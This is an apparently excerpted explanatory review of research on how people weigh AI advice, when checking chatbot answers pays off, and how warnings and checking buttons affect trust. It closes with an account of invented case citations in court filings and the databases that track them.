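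University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) identifies two causes. People gave too much weight to their own judgements, and they did not consistently apply what they knew about an adviser to each decision. The paper compares the second problem to thinking that an expert knows more on average, "but not in this particular case". In the second of the two experiments, the researchers told participants their own accuracy and each adviser's, and the same errors persisted.

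Older research on advice shows a similar pattern. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combines 129 datasets from 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the adviser's when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. If an adviser is clearly better than the person being advised, moving less than halfway is usually too little.

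These findings seem to conflict with those of Jones and colleagues, whose participants far too often followed an adviser that was never right. One likely reason is that the advisers in the dots task gave only an answer and a confidence rating, while the AI in the conversations gave arguments. Participants in the dots task had also seen the dots for themselves, whereas many participants in the conversations had little idea of the answer.

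The results with one-line hints support this explanation. After four correct hints, with feedback on each, only 25% of participants followed the fifth. The other 75% had just learned that the adviser had been right every time and that two of their own four confident answers were wrong. On that evidence, following the fifth hint would have been the better strategy, even though it turned out to be wrong.

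## Warnings, checking and how often people check

People who can't judge an answer by reading it can still look it up. A warning may remind them to check, and a link or button may make checking quicker. But checking takes time, and people have little reason to check an answer they think is probably right.

### When a check is worth the effort

Checking an answer pays off when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than the effort:

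p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, q is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss from acting on the error and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose a travel writer asks a chatbot when the Marley museum opened. Looking up the date takes two minutes and always settles the question, while fixing a printed error would take an hour. If the writer thinks the chatbot is wrong 9% of the time, checking saves 5.4 minutes on average, which is more than the two minutes it takes. If the date looks right and the writer puts the chance of error at 2%, checking saves only 1.2 minutes on average, so it makes sense to skip it.

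The weak point in this reasoning is the writer's estimate of p, the chance that the answer is wrong. An answer that looks right should lower this estimate only if right answers look better than wrong ones. A chatbot's "1987" looks as good as its "1986", whichever is correct, so the writer will tend to skip the check in both cases.

The browser logs that Yazan and colleagues collected fit this account. Participants were more likely to visit ordinary websites for questions they thought were hard for the chatbot. Once the researchers adjusted for this perceived difficulty, participants were no more likely to visit those sites when the chatbot was wrong. The estimate is imprecise, and a wrong answer could have multiplied the odds of a visit by anything from about 0.6 to 1.7.

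Checking can also fail. In the same experiment, people who visited more ordinary websites did not answer more questions correctly. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, so searching probably works better for most everyday questions. But Yazan and colleagues also describe five experiments, published by Aslett and colleagues in 2024, in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true.

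Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting other AI tools as a way to check answers, though their own analysis only weakly supports this. Participants who used other AI tools a lot were more accurate overall, but individuals were not detectably more accurate on the questions for which they used those tools more than usual. The heavy users may simply have been better at finding answers.

Checking everything is unrealistic, because 88% of the statements in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking, according to research cited by Yazan and colleagues. Checking less doesn't always do harm. In a 2025 experiment by Kaiser and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT to choose the best of several options visited fewer websites than people who used Google, but chose about as well.

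### A health chatbot with a button for checking

*Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar, *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, 2026) tested whether a warning or a checking tool makes people more sceptical of false information.

The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose one question from a prepared set and received a false answer. One answer claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. The chatbot used either a highly conversational style or a plainer one, and participants then rated how credible it was. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions:

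- no warning and no way to check
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer, which people could ignore
- a button that people had to click before they could continue

The icon alone did not make people more sceptical. McVerry reports that nearly half of the participants checked when they had the choice, and that trust fell only among people who clicked. Those who checked were also less likely to accept the false claims as accurate.

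The conversational style raised trust. Liao and Sundar propose that it did so by making people less inclined to think of the chatbot as mechanical and incapable of judgement. In an earlier conference abstract about the experiment, they instead emphasised the feeling that someone is present, so the effect of style is better established than the reason for it.

### Whether clicking caused the doubt

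The researchers assigned people to conditions at random, but people chose for themselves whether to click the button. Those who clicked may already have been suspicious. If so, they would have trusted the chatbot less than the others even if the button had done nothing.

The compulsory button helps to separate these explanations because both trusting and suspicious people had to click it. If clicking lowers anyone's trust by one point, average trust should be one point lower with the compulsory button than with no button, and about half a point lower with the optional button, which only half of the people click. If clicking doesn't affect trust, average trust should be the same in all three groups. People who clicked the optional button would still report less trust than those who ignored it, but only because suspicious people were more likely to click.

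The published abstract attributes the fall in credibility to "acting on" the check, and McVerry's account also combines people who had to click with people who chose to. If trust fell in the compulsory group as a whole, self-selection can't fully explain the fall. It could still exaggerate the difference between people who clicked the optional button and people who didn't.

A larger limitation is that every answer in the experiment was false, so a tool that made people doubt everything would have produced the same result as one that helped them find errors. Participants also chose from prepared questions, so most had little at stake and far less reason to check than someone deciding about their own cancer treatment.

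Checking tools may not make people better at checking on their own. Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of AI help with fact-checking, one that guided people through the reasoning and one that summarised the verdict. Both immediately made people more accurate and more confident. When the same people later judged new claims without help, they did no better than people who had read unrelated news.

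### Warnings that stress the risk of error

The icon in the health experiment was small, and a more prominent warning might work better. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people read a message about errors before they started work.

Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. A simulated AI labelled 60 pictures as positive or negative. It was right on 50 and wrong on the other 10, which all had the same 60–40 split between the colours. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

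In the first experiment, 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, read that 80% were correct, or read neither statement. In the second, half of the 198 people recruited online read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third repeated the second with 243 people and added a group that worked without the AI.

The table shows how often people followed the AI's advice. The rates for correct advice come from the pictures with the opposite 60–40 split, which should be about equally hard. The last column converts the rates to d′.

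| Experiment and message | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "20% wrong" | 93% | 13% | 2.6 |
| 1, "80% correct" | 94% | 20% | 2.4 |
| 1, no figure | 95% | 29% | 2.2 |
| 2, general warning | 94% | 17% | 2.5 |
| 2, no warning | 94% | 30% | 2.1 |
| 3, general warning | 95% | 32% | 2.1 |
| 3, no warning | 97% | 35% | 2.3 |

In the first two experiments, people who were warned about the AI's errors followed less of its wrong advice and almost as much of its right advice, which is the ideal result for a warning. The third experiment used the same general warning as the second but did not detect this benefit while the AI was on. People who had both the AI and the warning misclassified 32% of the pictures on which the AI gave wrong advice, compared with 4% for people who worked without the AI.

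The evidence about wording is also weak. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to state the error rate than the accuracy rate. The students who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than those who read "80% correct", but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

People followed wrong advice even when they knew roughly how often the AI failed. In the first experiment, the students who had read no figure gave the best estimate of its error rate (22%, when the true rate was about 17%), yet they followed the most wrong advice. In the third, more than 80% of the people who used the AI said they had noticed errors, and their estimates of its error rate averaged about 20%, but they still followed roughly a third of the wrong advice.

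These experiments gave warnings a good chance of working because people could check each recommendation in moments by looking at the picture beside it. A person who reads "AI can make mistakes" beneath a museum's opening date has nothing similar to look at, so the warning can only make them more doubtful in general, including about right answers. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which warnings about misinformation led people to judge true information false, even when the warnings also helped them identify false information.

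### A warning on every answer or only on doubtful ones

In the formula, a permanent warning raises p equally for every answer, while one that appears only when the system is likely to be wrong raises p for those answers and can lower it for the rest.

A hypothetical user has a chatbot that is right 90% of the time. Without a warning, the user accepts 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, and checks the rest. When answers carry a warning, the user is stricter and accepts 67% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones, but their own ability to tell right answers from wrong ones does not change.

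Now suppose the selective warning appears on half of the wrong answers and 17% of the right ones. The probabilities from the older language models that Steyvers and colleagues tested could separate wrong answers from right ones about this well.

| | No warning | Warning on every answer | Warning on doubtful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 67% | 86% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 80% | 50% | 65% |
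| d′ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Extra checks per 100 answers | – | 24 | 5 |
| Extra errors found per 100 answers, if every check works | – | 3 | 1.5 |

The user finds more errors with the permanent warning, but makes about eight extra checks for each error found, compared with about three with the selective warning. The user also doubts many more right answers. The permanent warning could still be better for medical doses, where one missed error may be worse than dozens of extra checks. For most everyday questions, the user would probably soon ignore it.

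Users may take the absence of a selective warning as a sign that an answer is safe, but half of the wrong answers in this example have no warning. If users trusted unmarked answers much more as a result, that could cancel the benefit of the warnings. Whether this happens depends on how many errors the system misses and on whether users understand that it misses some.

### Checking as a habit

Warnings are meant to make people check by making them less trusting. Pyae argues that checking can also be routine, like proofreading a letter. People proofread even when they think they write well, because every writer makes some mistakes and rereading takes little effort.

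When users decide whether to check an answer, how serious an error would be can matter more than how much they trust the system. Someone who believes that a chatbot is right 95% of the time trusts it a good deal, but a 5% chance of taking the wrong dose of a medicine easily justifies two minutes of checking. The same person can reasonably accept a film recommendation without checking it.

In Pyae's survey of frequent chatbot users, 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it, while 37% agreed that they generally trust a chatbot's answers and 16% disagreed. When asked what they always check, 68% chose facts, 52% numbers and 37% creative ideas. One respondent usually trusted the chatbot after giving it all the necessary data, but added, "i always check the response."

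The survey found no detectable link between trust and checking, but this result is tentative. When Pyae removed five people who had given identical answers to every question, the correlation changed from 0.01 to −0.12, which is compatible with either no relationship or a modest tendency for trusting people to check less. Most respondents were students, and nearly half studied or worked in computing, so they may have known more than most people about chatbots' errors.

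In the browser logs, by contrast, trusting participants were much less likely to visit other websites. But Yazan and colleagues measured trust at the end of the experiment, when people who had checked the answers had already discovered that about half were wrong. So checking may have lowered their trust, and low trust may also have led them to check. Together, the two studies suggest that trusting people often check less, but can still have a habit of checking.

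### How often people say they check, and how often they do

So many people now use chatbots that even small differences in how often they check the answers matter. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of American adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily.

Estimates of how often people check vary widely. Clear Spark Digital's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026) reports a survey of 2,127 American adults in which only 17% said they consistently checked AI answers, while 78.5% said they had made a real-life decision based on AI. This is a marketing firm's press release, so the figures are only a rough guide. In Pyae's survey, 67% agreed that they double-check before acting, but that is a much weaker claim than saying they check consistently.

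Logs aren't affected by people overstating their good habits. Most participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues visited ordinary websites either for every question or for none. But when they explained how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 said they checked under certain conditions, 33 said they always checked and 51 didn't mention checking.

These logs probably overstate everyday checking. Participants had to install the tracking software, and most people who started the survey left when they learned this. Those who stayed earned money for right answers and saw a "Web Search" button beside every question. Even so, the chatbot's own links accounted for only about 1% of their visits to ordinary websites. Most of those who checked ran their own search or went elsewhere.

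### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers have strong reasons to check the cases they cite. A court may fine them if a case doesn't exist, and finding out usually takes a minute or two. In 2023, a judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The incident was widely publicised, but many similar incidents have followed.

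Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. It held an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026, it held 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), a separate British list, reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

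*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the people responsible were representing themselves, but more than 800 of the cases in Charlotin's database involve licensed lawyers. An analysis of 114 American cases by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, found that the lawyers overwhelmingly came from small firms or worked alone. They may have had fewer colleagues to read their drafts. Many lawyers work in small practices, though, so the finding doesn't prove that they are more careless.

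These cases show that training and a professional duty to check don't guarantee that people will check. They can't be used to estimate how often lawyers fail to check, because Charlotin counts only decisions in which a court found or, occasionally, suspected material invented by AI. The database omits unchecked citations that happened to be correct and errors that nobody noticed. Hicks cites an industry report that most legal professionals now use general AI tools at work, so 800 cases worldwide may be a very small share of their filings. Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

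The number of new cases also seems to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, lawyers may be checking no more than before but receiving fewer invented cases from AI.

Some of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years. That is about 230 more than the database held in late December 2025. If the quarterly figures refer to the dates of the decisions, he must have added many older cases later, and the counts for recent months will probably grow too.

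Invented cases are also the easiest legal errors to catch. Free Law Project, the non-profit organisation that published Hicks's article, offers a free tool that looks up a citation and shows whether the case exists. The tool can't show whether a later court has overturned the case, and someone has to read the case to tell whether it supports the lawyer's argument. Hicks adds that even the strongest models sometimes concede points that a client did not need to give up, which only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice. As models invent fewer cases, a larger share of their errors will be ones that take longer to find.
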